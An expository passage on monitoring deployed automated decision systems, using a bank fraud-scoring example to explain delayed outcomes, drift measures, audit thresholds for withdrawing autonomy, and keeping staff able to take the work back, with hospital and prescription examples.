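Some outcomes become known only after a delay. Suppose customers report 40% of frauds within a week and the rest over the next two months. The bank expects 18 frauds among the 9,000 payments in its lowest group, so after a week it should have heard of about 7. If the fraud rate doubled, it would have heard of about 14, which is below 18 but twice the usual number after one week. The bank should compare the frauds reported for each week's payments with those reported for earlier payments at the same age.

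Changes in the scores show up immediately, because the bank can count how many payments fall into each group without waiting for outcomes. A common measure of such drift is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (current share − usual share) × ln(current share / usual share)

Counting the cases in each action's range is more useful to the bank than a general index. If the 5% group grows from 8% to 12% of payments and the lowest group shrinks from 90% to 86%, the number of payments for the analyst rises from 950 to 1,350. The index is only 0.018, and by a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is no cause for concern. Neither method detects a new kind of fraud that gets the same low scores as ordinary purchases, so the bank still needs audits.

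Complaints can reveal a fault within hours, especially if many customers in one city find their cards blocked on the same morning. But like appeals, they miss many errors, so the bank should investigate any sudden rise and not take an absence of complaints as proof that the system is safe.

The organisation should decide in advance which audit results will lead it to return decisions to people. Suppose it audits 6,000 automated decisions a month against an error budget of 0.05%. A system exactly at the budget would average 3 errors a month in the audit. If the organisation withdraws autonomy at 8 or more errors, it will withdraw it from such a system by chance about once in seven years. The same limit will trigger a withdrawal in 91% of months if the error rate rises to four times the budget, but in only 26% if it rises to twice the budget. At a lower limit, such as 6 errors, the organisation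 can investigate and automate a narrower range of cases. It should stop the system after a single grave harm, regardless of the error count.

Withdrawing a system's autonomy should require less evidence than extending it if a mistaken withdrawal only means paying for unnecessary reviews, while a mistaken extension may injure people. This condition holds only if people can safely take over from the system.

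### People who can take the work back

The bank can't have its analysts review every payment, because 10,000 payments at three minutes each would take 500 hours, more than ten times its usual review work. It could use the previous version of the model or a simple rule for most payments, and have analysts review the most doubtful ones. Letting every payment through during the repair would cost $15,420 more per 10,000 payments than the bank's usual arrangement with an analyst who catches 80% of frauds.

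Hospitals face the same problem when automation saves staff time. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, returning from AI-supported reading to standard double reading would have required about 79% more readings. A hospital that had reduced its number of radiologists to match the lighter workload could not switch back in a week, and women would wait longer for results. Such a hospital therefore needs an agreement with other hospitals, reserve staff or a plan for which women to screen first.

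The staff must also have kept their skills. The organisation can keep them in practice by permanently leaving them a small random share of cases, and can use their results to check whether the system is still better than they are. It can also rehearse by switching the system off for a day when extra staff are available, to see how long the queue gets.

Stopping an automated system can itself cause harm. If Utah suspended automated prescription renewals overnight, some patients would be about to run out of blood pressure tablets or antidepressants. Doctors would have to take over their requests that day, starting with the patients for whom a missed dose would be most dangerous.
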